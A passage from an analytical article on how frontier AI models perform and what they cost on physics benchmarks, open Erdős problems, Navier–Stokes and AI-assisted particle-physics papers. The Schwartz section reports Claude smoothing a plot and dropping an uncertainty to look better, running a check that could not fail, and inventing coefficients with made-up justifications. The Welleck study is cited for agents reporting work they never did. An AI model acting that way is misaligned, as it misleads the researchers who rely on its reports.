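| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $240 | $5.23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $95 | $2.79 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $37 | $1.39 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $312 | $14.84 |

The costs are at list prices. For GLM, the organisers actually paid $180 for both runs together through a subscription.

Astra's cost averaged $2.33 per problem but varied a lot. The microbe problem cost 67 cents, and one about particles caught between two vortices cost $10.30. Four linked problems, in which the agent writes a program from scratch to calculate the behaviour of electrons in a crystal, cost about $23 together, a fifth of the total.

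These figures leave out the cost of computing time, which must have been small. Two processors running for eight hours at five cents an hour each would add 80 cents. The test therefore covers only calculations that a very modest computer can do, with far less power than the 96 processors Claude used for a week on the nine-loop amplitude.

DeepSeek was the cheapest per correct answer, but a user would not know which 27 of its 50 answers were correct. If an expert charged $10 to check each answer, a correct, checked answer would cost about $20 with DeepSeek and $12.60 with Astra, and the gap would widen if checking cost more.

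### What the models had memorised

The agents did almost as well without the web. Astra solved three fewer problems, two of which it wrongly declared impossible, and Opus solved 46 with or without it. Many of the problems rely on formulas from specialised papers that the agents did not receive. One uses notation that a person could not understand without looking up the paper it comes from. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature.

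Because the answers are withheld, a model cannot recall the Page time in four dimensions, but it may well recall how someone calculated it in five. This is legitimate, since physicists also learn methods from papers. But it means that a high score shows how well a model can find, recall and adapt known methods, which is a narrower skill than working out a method for itself.

Having the paper sometimes led the models into errors. Gemini and GLM found the five-dimensional formulas for the Page time and used them without the necessary changes. Opus copied the starting conditions for the vortex problem from a related paper, although the question specified different ones. It did not make that mistake without web access.

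### From 60% to 49 out of 50

At a colloquium in September, Raju reported that leading models could solve about 60% of the problems. According to Kagan-Kans, Astra solved nearly 90% once the full set was ready. The paper gives 49 out of 50, or 98%.

The rise from 60% to nearly 90% is an imperfect measure of progress. The September figure was preliminary, the problem set was still incomplete, and wrong reference answers may already have lowered the score. A stronger model probably explains much of the rise, but nobody has published a comparison using the same problems and answer key.

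Astra's score rose from nearly 90% to 98% because of corrections to the reference answers. The organisers had given Astra the human solutions and asked it to find its own mistakes. Its output instead placed the mistakes in the human solutions. The organisers consulted the contributors, who found subtle errors in their own work, and in every such case the corrected answer matched Astra's. If "nearly 90%" means 44 out of 50, the contributors corrected five answers.

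One risk of this procedure is that a model that sees a rival solution can argue persuasively for its own. But Astra had given its answer before it saw the human one, and the contributors redid their own calculations. Two people, or a person and a machine, are unlikely to arrive at the same hard-to-guess number by chance. The contributors could see Astra's argument, though, so their corrections were not fully independent.

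The disputed answers are also evidence against a leak, at least on these problems. If Astra had learned the contributors' answers in training, it should have repeated their mistakes, and it evidently did not.

One of the mistaken contributors was Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who told Kagan-Kans about his mistake. Karch now gives Astra one of his old papers a day to check. "Pretty much every paper that I send it, it has something to say," Karch said. We can't tell from this how many of the comments identify real errors. OpenAI gives Karch his ChatGPT subscription for free.

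The corrections may not have caught every error. The organisers closely examined the problems where Astra and the contributor disagreed, but had much less reason to recheck those where the two agreed. Astra and the contributor could have made the same mistake, just as Claude's two routes to the nine-loop amplitude could have shared an error.

### CritPt's misleading scores

In mid-September, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32% on CritPt's public leaderboard, which the testing company Artificial Analysis runs, and GPT-6 Astra did no better (Sous, 2026, *Is Physics Dead?*). Yet Astra solved 98% of TheoPhysEval, whose problems Chandra and colleagues think are more advanced on average than CritPt's.

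Errors in the marking seem to explain much of the gap. John Sous and other researchers at Yale had experts review six physics benchmarks, including CritPt. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that of 250 answers marked wrong, only 12 contained a genuine physics error by the model. The rest involved such things as wrong reference answers, ambiguous questions and faulty grading. The experts then corrected the answers and repaired or removed the bad questions. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test that covers many subjects, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, according to Sous (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*

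The corrected figure on CritPt is 94.4%, but it isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard's 32%. It covers only the 54 challenges that the experts kept, and it counts a challenge as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. The model solved 51 of those 54, so even if it had failed the other 17 challenges, it would have solved 72% of the full set within four attempts.

The tools may matter too. Chandra and colleagues point out that most benchmarks don't give agents all the tools they would have in real research. To separate the two effects, someone would have to run the same model on the corrected CritPt with and without those tools.

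### The problem nobody solved

Astra failed only one problem, which no other agent solved either. The solver sees a curve and must find a differential equation that produces it, using at most five terms, all with round coefficients, and no derivative beyond the first. The contributor started from an equation and drew its curve, which is easy, but the solver has to work backwards. Answers are also hard to mark because different equations can share a solution. For example, y = eᵗ satisfies both y′ = y and (y′)² = y².

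The solution also depends on what Chandra and colleagues call "some play on the terms" of the question, and Kagan-Kans calls it something of a trick question. The organisers kept it because researchers sometimes have to bend a rule to explain imprecise data. That is reasonable, but a single trick question is weak evidence of a general inability to work backwards from data. Astra's failed attempt cost only 42 cents, less than its attempts at almost any other problem, while Opus's cost $16.72 and also failed.

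### Comparing models

A set of problems with one marking key is a good way to compare models, as long as the differences are large. Astra solved every problem DeepSeek solved and 22 more, too many to plausibly be luck. It also solved every problem Opus solved, but only three more. If the two were equally good, three disagreements would all favour the same model one time in four, so the test doesn't show which is better, especially since each agent made only one run with web search.

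The number of independent problems is also somewhat smaller than 50, because some of them are linked. In the run with web search, GLM made a sign error early in the linked problems about electrons, and the error carried into later ones. This is the main reason it scored lower with the web than without it.

Comparing Astra with people is harder, because no group of physicists has attempted the 50 problems under the same conditions. "About a day" is an estimate for a leading specialist in exactly the right area. The closest thing to a human score is the contributors' own accuracy, which would be about 90% if they made five mistakes. But they chose their own problems, and some had help from AI. Astra's breadth is easier to establish, because the organisers doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the set.

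### Correct answers to questions already settled

Astra got 49 answers right, and experts had worked out each of them separately, which is strong evidence that these results are correct. It is less clear whether they matter. At least one person already knew each answer or thought it worth a day's work, but the organisers deliberately left out anything important enough to publish soon. A result new to the whole field cannot appear in such a test, because somebody must know the answer to mark it.

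The budget is also unusually clear for a test of this kind. TheoPhysEval lists the tokens and model cost for every problem, including the failures, and no one helped the agents. The main missing cost is the time people spent writing and correcting the reference answers, which was probably far more expensive than running all five agents. A physicist who uses Astra on a new problem avoids that expense but has no reference answer to check against.

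The score provides almost no evidence about whether an agent found a new method. Each contributor could solve their problem with known techniques, so an agent needed no new ones. An agent that found an elegant shortcut would have received the same mark as one that followed the published procedure. The organisers analysed errors but did not report looking for new methods among the correct solutions.

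Chandra and colleagues add that a well-defined calculation comes late in research, after physicists have constructed a theory, chosen a question to answer with it and turned that question into something they can compute. In the team's experience, current agents are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard. The team acknowledges that it hasn't measured this and that other researchers may have a different impression.

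### The ceiling set by human answers

Errors in the reference answers limit how high a model can score on a test of this kind. If five of the 50 answers are wrong, a solver that gets every problem right will score 90%, because the markers will reject its correct answers to the other five. By this reckoning, Astra was already within one problem of that maximum score before anyone corrected the answers. The errors also make the strongest models look closer to the rest than they are, because a less accurate model would have missed some of those problems anyway.

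Correcting the answer key removes this distortion, but the problems still can't be harder than what the contributors can solve themselves in the time they are willing to give. Astra scored 49 and the remaining problem is a trick, so a much better model could score at most one point more. Raju told Kagan-Kans that there would be no second version because "we've kind of hit the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do".

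Harder tests still seem possible. Physicists could spend a month on each problem instead of a day, though few would do so and then keep the result secret. They could also write more problems like the one Astra missed, but the organisers chose not to, because a set designed to defeat AI would no longer represent ordinary research. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, is meant to keep growing. It began with 63 problems that test whether a model can reproduce research and 43 that test whether it can extend research. New problems reduce the risk that a model has memorised the answers, but they must also be harder if the benchmark is to measure greater ability.

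A test can avoid the ceiling if its answers are much easier to check than to find, as with the factors of RSA-896, the nine-loop amplitude, and some problems that are still unsolved. Without such a check, experts can at least specify in advance what a good answer must contain. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a test in which scientists at US national laboratories did this for their own unpublished research directions. Nine agents wrote 135 follow-up papers. None met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they reported work the agent had never done or numbers that contradicted its own records.

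## Open Erdős problems at a fixed $300 each

A test of open problems has no ceiling like TheoPhysEval's, because nobody has to know the answers in advance. FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI announced on 1 September 2026, consists of 68 conjectures from the collection of Erdős problems, all open in August. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 per attempt, and accepted only formal proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other models solved none. In extra attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra solved three more, which left 63 open.

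### Choosing the problems first

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that collects Erdős's problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 1,217 of them, 652 of which were still unsolved at the time. The problems vary enormously, and many of those that AI had solved were obscure and required only small changes to well-known techniques.

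Bloom therefore picked the open problems he considered most interesting and difficult. He required that a solution to any of them, if found by a person, would merit a paper in a high-level journal. This settled half of the result question, whether a solution would matter, before any model had tried. Bloom estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard.

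Bloom admits that the choice is personal. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. A single insight might conceivably settle all seven. One famous problem, about colouring the plane, appears as three conjectures, one for each possible answer.

Each conjecture is stated in Lean, and a model had to prove or disprove it. Fifty of the statements came from Google DeepMind's library of formal conjectures. Epoch AI had an AI write the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. A program called Comparator checked that each proof matched the given statement exactly and added no assumptions. The test needs neither reference answers nor a second AI model to mark the proofs. The main remaining risk is that a Lean statement doesn't match the problem Erdős meant.

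The requirement can also make a model look weaker than it is. An earlier AI proof about distances between points took 18 pages in words but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a theorem the proof relied on. A model that failed here may have had a correct argument but used up the $300 while formalising it.

### One attempt per problem

Three of the models came from OpenAI (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and a pre-release GPT-6 Astra) and two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1). They received no hints and had no internet access, but they could run code and search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. An attempt ended when the model had a proof, had spent $300 or had worked for 72 hours.

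Astra disproved problem 74 for $218 in 15 hours and proved problem 126 for $247 in 16 hours, a score of 3%.

Attempts could exceed the $300 limit because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices. Epoch AI's program used the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol instead, which turned out to be about half as high, so attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices, which excluded a $405 disproof of problem 1. They could not correct the budget figures the agent had seen during the run. Its budget tool showed about $160 when it had actually spent $300, so it may have paced itself differently than it would have with accurate figures. At the true prices, the run cost about $37,000. It would have cost about $20,000 if the limit had been properly enforced.

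### What more money and more attempts added

Epoch AI also ran less systematic attempts with Astra, varying the budget, the agent's set-up and the number of tries per problem. It did not count these attempts in the score. Together with the main run, they produced five solutions.

| Problem | What Astra showed | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums can be denser than Erdős thought | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
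| 74 | A network close enough to being two-colourable needs at most three colours | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | The sums of pairs from n numbers involve at least about √n different primes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | A network with enough connections contains every tree of a given size | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Every fractional growth rate in a certain range occurs for some network | 1 of 3 | $617 |

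Problem 1, from 1931, is the oldest. The subsets of {1, 2, 4, 8} have 16 different sums, and so do those of {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is only 7. Erdős conjectured that if all the subsets of n positive whole numbers have different sums, the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In the best earlier construction, the largest number was about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra proved that it can be below any given fraction of 2ⁿ, though the proof does not show how many numbers such a set needs.

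Astra solved two of the problems in more than one way. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think there are three different arguments among its six disproofs of problem 74 and three among its four proofs of problem 126. Bloom considers the proof of problem 571 the hardest of the five and expects mathematicians to need some time to work out how it relates to earlier research.

The extra attempts raised the share of problems solved from 3% to 7%, but all attempts together cost more than $220,000. More attempts raise any score if one success is enough for a problem to count as solved. A model with a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 70% chance of solving it within three attempts and a 96% chance within eight, although the model is no better. A test therefore has to fix the number of attempts as well as the budget for each. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026)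 describes a related set of open problems on which every model gets four attempts of a million output tokens each.

However, repeated attempts help more on some problems than on others. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts. It failed in all 172 attempts at 56 of the problems that stayed open, trying each two to five times. So the 3% score is not Astra's chance of solving any given problem. A customer who paid for the whole $300 run again would probably get the same two solutions, because every success on the other three problems cost more than $300. Still, Astra may be able to solve some of the 63 open problems, since it would fail three times in a row 30% of the time on a problem it can solve one time in three.

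### A short proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture

Problem 548 is the Erdős–Sós conjecture from the early 1960s, and its solution is short enough to explain here. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. A vertex's degree is the number of edges that meet at it. A tree is a connected graph without closed loops. The conjecture is that a graph with average degree greater than t − 2 contains every tree with t vertices.

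For t = 4 there are two trees, a path through four vertices and a star with three arms. Any graph with average degree above 2 contains both. An average of exactly 2 is not enough, because a triangle has average degree 2 but only three vertices.

Wood (2026), in *The Erdős–Sós Theorem*, sets out Astra's argument. Take a graph with n vertices and m edges, and write the vertices in a row in some order, v₁, v₂, ..., vₙ. Mark position i whenever vᵢ is a neighbour of v₁. Over all n! possible orders, the number of marks is

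2m × (n−1)!

because either end of each edge can come first, and the other n − 1 vertices can then follow in any order.

Now choose a tree T with t vertices and pick one of them as its root. Call a mark at position i good if the first i vertices of the row contain a copy of T with its root at v₁, and bad if they do not. The central claim is

number of bad marks ≤ (t − 2) × n!

or at most t − 2 per order on average. If the graph contains no copy of T, every mark is bad, so 2m × (n−1)! ≤ (t − 2) × n!. Dividing both sides by n! gives 2m/n ≤ t − 2, and 2m/n is the average degree. A graph with a higher average degree must therefore contain T.

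The claim is easy to prove for a star with its root at the centre. A mark is good once v₁ has t − 1 neighbours up to that point, so only the first t − 2 marks in each row are bad. For other trees, the proof builds up from smaller ones, starting with a single edge, for which every mark is good. It then splits into two cases.

1. **The root is the tip of a branch.** Remove it, and make its neighbour the root of the smaller tree that remains. In each row, set aside the first mark that is good for the smaller tree. At any later mark i, a copy of the smaller tree already lies before vᵢ. Reverse the first i vertices, so that vᵢ comes first and v₁ moves to position i. The two are neighbours, so vᵢ can serve as the missing tip, and the new mark is good for T. Reversing again restores the old row, so different marks never lead to the same new one. T therefore has at most one more bad mark per row,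 on average, than the smaller tree.

2. **The root has two or more branches.** Split T at the root into two smaller trees, T₁ and T₂. Consider the marks that are good for T₁ but bad for T, and set aside the first of them in each row, at position j. For any later one, at position i, move the vertices from j + 1 to i forward, to just behind v₁. If the resulting mark were good for T₂, there would be a copy of T₂ among v₁ and the vertices that moved, and a copy of T₁ among v₁ and the vertices up to j. Together they would form T, but the original mark was bad for T. The new mark must therefore be bad for T₂. Wood shows that here, too, different marks lead to different new ones. T thus has at most as many bad marks as T₁ and T₂ together, plus one per row.

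In the second case, let T₁ and T₂ have t₁ and t₂ vertices. Both include the root, so t₁ + t₂ = t + 1. The limit per row is (t₁ − 2) + (t₂ − 2) + 1 = t − 2, as the claim requires.

### Known tools in a new arrangement

The proof uses standard techniques of counting one thing in two ways, rearranging lists and building up from smaller cases. A good undergraduate could follow the whole argument, yet specialists had worked on the conjecture for about 60 years. In the 1990s, four of them announced a proof for sufficiently large trees. Wood describes that proof as long and complicated, and as far as Wood knows, they never wrote it out in full.

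Other mathematicians have since found the argument useful. Frederickson's *Erdős-Sós via random cyclic orderings* (2026) simplifies it by placing the vertices in a circle, and lists eight other papers that explain, simplify or extend it. Some of these papers, including two whose proofs Astra found, settle a harder version for hypergraphs, whose edges can join more than two vertices. *Are trees really just butterflies in disguise?* (2026) adapts the same counting argument to a more general conjecture, in a section its authors wrote without AI.

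The answer to the method question is a qualified yes. Astra used known techniques, but in an argument that specialists treat as new and have put to further use. Perhaps one can't ask more of most proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that an overlooked small change to existing methods may solve even a famous problem, and that experts need time to distinguish such a change from a significant new idea.

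People were also making progress without AI. Reed and Stein (2026) had the partial proof in *The extremal cases of the Erdős–Sós conjecture* ready in June but posted it only after Astra's proof appeared. They accept that the AI proof has eclipsed their result but expect their methods to be useful for related conjectures.

### What one success appears to cost

Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint in a 2026 lecture about AI results in mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Their own figures show how much this selective reporting can matter. Each row below covers the same model and the same set of problems.

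| Attempts that the report includes | Spending | Solutions | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cheapest success on problem 74 | $47 | 1 | $47 |
| The success on problem 74 in the main run | $218 | 1 | $218 |
| All 68 attempts in the main run, at the $300 limit | At most $20,400 | 2 | At most $10,200 |
| All attempts, including those with larger budgets | Over $220,000 | 5 | Over $44,000 |

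An announcement could truthfully give the first figure, even though the last is more than 900 times as large. Readers could not notice the difference without knowing how many other attempts there had been.

Fixing the problems in advance prevents a tester from dropping the ones that the model failed. Astra would have scored 100% on a test assembled afterwards from the five solved problems. The budget also has to be fixed in advance, because the score depends on it and a tester who had seen the results could choose the limit that looked best. In the main run, Astra would have solved no problems with a limit of $200, two with $300 and three with $410.

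A month earlier, in August 2026, OpenAI had announced results on ten problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) took this to mean less than $2,000 for each, and pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

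OpenAI's next large release did include the number of problems the model was given. DeBardeleben reports that an internal model received about 4,000 open problems and produced results on 372 of them, using about three hours of computing per result on average. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate the cost of this computing at $100 to $1,000 per result. If the failures used as much computing as the successes, the cost per result including failures was about 11 times as high, or $1,100 to $11,000. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, and 42% came with a complete formal proof. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

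By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems on Bloom's list had solutions, many of them from OpenAI's release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). This is 12 more than Astra had solved by 1 September, so a good part of what was out of reach then was solved within two months. But the 17 solutions do not amount to a 25% score on the test, because the other solvers did not have to work within $300 per problem. Future models may also learn the published solutions in training. Epoch AI can deal with this by comparing models only on problems that were still open when the models' training data ended.

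### Navier–Stokes without a limit

OpenAI spent far more on Navier–Stokes, one of the Millennium problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without bound in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 agents running an unreleased model more capable than Astra. They reached the solution 88 hours after the first agents started, and Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean.

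On 4gravitons, von Hippel contrasts the $15 million spent on Navier–Stokes with the roughly $1,000 spent on the nine-loop amplitude. OpenAI's account gives no price. The $15 million figure seems to come from Willison, who multiplied the 300 billion tokens that the agents wrote by Astra's public price of $50 per million. But those tokens cover every problem in the effort, including the other open Millennium problems. Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion, or $6.5 million at the same price. That fits the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI executives told reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Both estimates use a different model's price and leave out the cost of the text that the agents read.

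The larger figure better reflects the whole effort because it includes the failures, but it also covers the work on a second major result. Nearly 100 agents working for about 50 hours had shown that a similar breakdown can occur in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity.

The price of a proof does not affect the answer to the result question. A formal proof that cost $6.5 million is just as reliable as one that cost $363, and the $1 million prize offered since 2000 leaves little doubt that the problem matters.

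The budget question is harder to answer because OpenAI announced no limit beforehand, and an effort that continues until it succeeds cannot go over budget. The final bill shows that this amount was enough once, but not whether a tenth would have been enough or whether a second run would succeed. For $6.5 million, Epoch AI could have repeated its 68-problem run about 320 times and measured how often each problem was solved.

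The cost also excludes human time. OpenAI's staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, moved agents to Navier–Stokes after the Euler result, and used the company's coding tool, Codex, to pass the most useful insights from one group to another. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians.

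They had also started because of a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. The rumour came from the work of Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who, Willison writes, had spent almost a year on related problems with the help of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents did not see this work before it was released, and that the proofs differ significantly. It thinks de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it cannot rule this out. If the data did help, some of the human work behind the result is not included in anyone's accounts.

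## Two particle-physics papers written with AI, and who supplied the ideas

It is hard to tell how much the Navier–Stokes proof relied on other people's work. Two particle-physics papers from early 2026 are easier to judge because the physicists involved have described who did what. In the first, OpenAI's models found and proved a formula after a group of physicists had been stuck for more than a year. In the second, Matthew Schwartz of Harvard directed Claude through a calculation he was confident he could do himself.

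People can guide an AI by choosing the problem or the approach, finding the key step, carrying it out, or checking the result. In the nine-loop run, Claude apparently did everything between the choice of problem and Dixon's check. The guidance in these two projects was more mixed.

### Gluon amplitudes that were supposed to be zero

Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, study gluons at tree level, the simplest term in the series, which has no loops. A gluon has positive helicity if its spin points in its direction of travel, and negative helicity if its spin points the opposite way. Parke and Taylor published a short formula in 1986 for the amplitude when exactly two gluons have negative helicity. When only one does, textbooks usually say the amplitude is zero.

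The textbook argument counts momenta. Each of the n gluons has a polarization vector, and the calculation must multiply each one by another polarization vector or by a momentum. A suitable choice of reference direction makes every product of two polarization vectors zero, so a nonzero result would require n momenta, but the diagrams supply at most n − 2.

But this choice is impossible when the momenta line up in a special way, because some of the polarization vectors become infinite. This alignment, which the paper calls the half-collinear regime, requires complex momenta or a mathematical spacetime with two time and two space dimensions. The result therefore predicts nothing new for a real collider, though physicists often study amplitudes at such unphysical momenta to learn about a theory's structure.

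People found this loophole. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) traces the underlying observation to earlier papers by Edward Witten and by Roiban, Spradlin and Volovich, the same Volovich who later proposed nine loops as a benchmark. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and might want to play down the role of OpenAI's models, but the gluon paper itself cites these earlier papers.

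### What the formula says

The physicists derived a procedure for computing the amplitude, and Guevara worked out the cases up to six gluons by hand. The six-gluon expression has 32 terms. In the spring of 2025, the group gave the problem to ChatGPT. "It just fumbled," Andrew Strominger, one of the physicists, recalls in Harvard's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026).

GPT-5.2 Pro did much better early in 2026. It simplified the expressions for a narrower case, in which gluon 1 comes in and decays into all the others. They became short products, and from their pattern the model conjectured a formula for any number of gluons:

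A = ½[sg(2, 3) + sg(1, 2)] × ½[sg(3, 4) + sg(1, 2+3)] × ... × ½[sg(n−1, n) + sg(1, 2+...+(n−1))]

Here A is the amplitude with a standard factor removed, and sg is +1 or −1, depending on the sign of a quantity computed from two momenta. The expression 2+3 means the combined momentum of gluons 2 and 3.

The formula is easier to understand as a set of comparisons. Each outgoing gluon has a number that describes its direction, and the numbers are listed in the gluons' fixed order. Each cut between neighbours in the list gives two comparisons, one between the two neighbours and one between the energy-weighted averages of everything to the left and everything to the right. The cut contributes +1 if the left is larger both times, −1 if it is smaller both times, and 0 if the comparisons disagree. A is the product of all these contributions.

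Suppose three outgoing gluons have equal energy and the numbers 3, 2, 1. At the first cut, 3 is larger than both 2 and 1.5, the average of the other two numbers. At the second cut, 2 is larger than 1, and so is 2.5, the average of 3 and 2, so A = 1. For the numbers 4, 1, 2, the first cut again gives +1. At the second cut, 1 is smaller than 2, but the average of 4 and 1 is 2.5, which is larger than 2, so A = 0. The expression worked out by hand for this case, ½[sg(2, 3) sg(4, 1) + sg(1, 2) sg(3, 4)], gives the same two values.

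### The 12-hour proof and the checks

The physicists then gave the problem to an internal OpenAI system based on GPT-5.2. It worked for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) calls this a "formal proof", but the physics paper gives an ordinary written proof, with no version in a formal language such as Lean.

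The proof begins with a sum over all the ways to divide the list of gluons into blocks. Most terms contain a factor that is nonzero only if the two comparisons disagree at every cut. An identity shows that they can't. For each cut, take

(difference between neighbours) × (difference between averages) × (energy on the left × energy on the right ÷ total energy)

The sum of these products over all cuts equals the sum of each gluon's energy times the square of its distance from the overall average. That sum is positive unless all the numbers are equal. For 4, 1, 2, the two products are 5 and −1/3, and both sums are 14/3. At least one product must therefore be positive, so the comparisons agree at that cut. Every term that is nonzero only when the comparisons disagree at every cut therefore vanishes. The one remaining term is nonzero only when they agree at every cut, and it equals the conjectured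 formula.

The physicists checked the formula by hand against the Berends–Giele recursion, a 1988 method that builds amplitudes for many gluons from those for fewer. The recursion is equivalent to adding up all the Feynman diagrams, so the check tested the answer directly.

They also used Weinberg's soft theorem. As one gluon's energy falls to zero, the theorem requires the amplitude to become the amplitude for the remaining gluons, multiplied by a known factor. If the last gluon loses its energy, it no longer affects the averages at the earlier cuts, and the final cut contributes the required factor, ½[sg(n−1, n) + sg(n, 1)]. Confirming the theorem for the other outgoing gluons takes more work. The group spent a week checking the solution and writing the paper.

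### How impressive was it?

Lupsasca, who had moved from Vanderbilt University to OpenAI, told Harvard that the amplitudes result was the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI. Von Hippel was less impressed in 4gravitons' *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You’d Like* (13 March 2026). He thought that a student could simplify the expressions with standard algebra software, perhaps after a couple of weeks of floundering, and that the general formula was then easy to guess.

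The proof interested him more. It starts from ideas in time-ordered perturbation theory, an old approach to particle physics that none of the paper's physicists was known for using regularly. A student who brought in such an idea would have shown initiative by talking to people outside their own group, but a language model has read papers from the whole field, so he found this less impressive in a model, though still useful. He compared the whole 12-hour run to several months' work by "an unusually bright student".

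Krys, who wrote a PhD thesis on amplitudes, was more impressed. In *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*, Krys put the chance of finding the proof without strong assistance at less than 5%. Krys also argued that simplifying the expressions takes skill, because someone has to tell the software which manipulations to apply and in what order.

The two assessments are closer than they sound. Von Hippel allowed that some of the paper's physicists might not have been able to do the model's part quickly. Their year without progress suggests that the simplification was hard for them, though not necessarily for others in the field. Strominger was unsure how hard it was even for them, and told Harvard they might have found a trick the next day or never.

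A separate dispute concerned the loophole. In a comment on von Hippel's post, Vasily Sotnikov objected to the suggestion that everyone had been wrong for decades. He argued that specialists should hardly be surprised that the amplitude can be nonzero with complex momenta, since the three-gluon amplitude exists for essentially the same reason. Von Hippel replied that few people had probably thought it through, which was reason enough for a paper. If Sotnikov is right, the loophole was less of a discovery, but that reduces the credit due to the people more than that due to the AI.

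### The missing prompts

Nobody has published the prompts for the gluon paper, and accounts of one important choice differ. Latent Space's *Doing Vibe Physics*, based on an interview with Lupsasca, credits the model with finding the half-collinear regime, but its footnote describes the narrower case of one particle decaying into all the others. The physicists had already found the half-collinear regime. Von Hippel and Krys both credit GPT-5.2 Pro with finding, or helping to find, the decay case. If a physicist suggested looking for a special case, a person supplied part of the approach.

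Von Hippel also wanted to know how much the internal system had cost to run and whether it had succeeded on the first attempt. The result is well supported, but without those answers nobody outside the project can work out what it cost to produce.

The sequel, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), extends the result to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. It is better documented than the first paper because OpenAI (2026) published a 110-page transcript of the work. According to Latent Space, in most of his later messages Lupsasca agreed to whatever the model had proposed to do next. The model produced the material in less than three days, and the physicists spent three weeks verifying it.

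The model seems to have received little guidance in that chat, but it started from the gluon paper, which gave it a problem, a loophole and an example of a successful proof. It still had to bring in techniques needed for gravitons but not for gluons, and Krys found this very impressive.

### Schwartz's calculation with Claude

The C-parameter is a number between 0 and 1 that describes the spray of particles after an electron and a positron collide. It is 0 for two narrow jets in opposite directions and 1 for an even spread. For three outgoing particles without mass,

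C = 6(1−x₁)(1−x₂)(1−x₃)/(x₁x₂x₃)

where each x is a particle's energy divided by half the total, so that the three add up to 2. C is largest when they share the energy equally. Each x is then 2/3, and C = 3/4.

Only collisions with more outgoing particles can produce values above 3/4, so the simplest prediction ends abruptly there. Adding the next corrections produces a false spike. Physicists call this trouble spot the Sudakov shoulder. They repair the prediction with resummation, which adds up the most troublesome part of every correction in the series.

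Schwartz chose a problem of the kind he would give a second-year graduate student, with established methods and an answer he could check. He first asked all the leading models to write the whole paper from a single prompt, and they all failed. He then limited himself to directing Claude Opus 4.5 by text. He could not edit its files or paste in his own calculations, but he could pass on work by GPT and Gemini.

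Claude wrote a 20-page draft within three days. It looked professional, but its central formula was wrong, and Schwartz spent hours finding the error. The formula divides the prediction into parts for the initial collision, the jets and the low-energy radiation, and the error was in the jet part. Schwartz told Claude to "derive and calculate a new jet function from first principles", and it did so correctly.

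There were many other faults:

- Claude left one source of uncertainty out of a plot because it looked too large, then smoothed the curve to make it look better.
- It asserted without a derivation that low-energy radiation changes C in direct proportion to its energy. When it worked this out, the change depended on the square of the momentum out of the plane.
- One of its checks could not fail, because it multiplied a formula by 1 and compared the product with the original.
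- It invented coefficients that were not in the paper and wrote justifications for them.

Claude also needed Schwartz to tell it which standard tests to apply. It could then run each one in about five minutes, where a student might need two weeks. Each test revealed more errors.

Schwartz estimates that the two-week project would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a second-year student. The faults are those of a model from late 2025. Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the much newer Fable 5.2 had completed a calculation that physicists had set up more than 20 years earlier.

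### Who did what

| Stage | Gluon paper | C-parameter paper |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Physicists | Schwartz |
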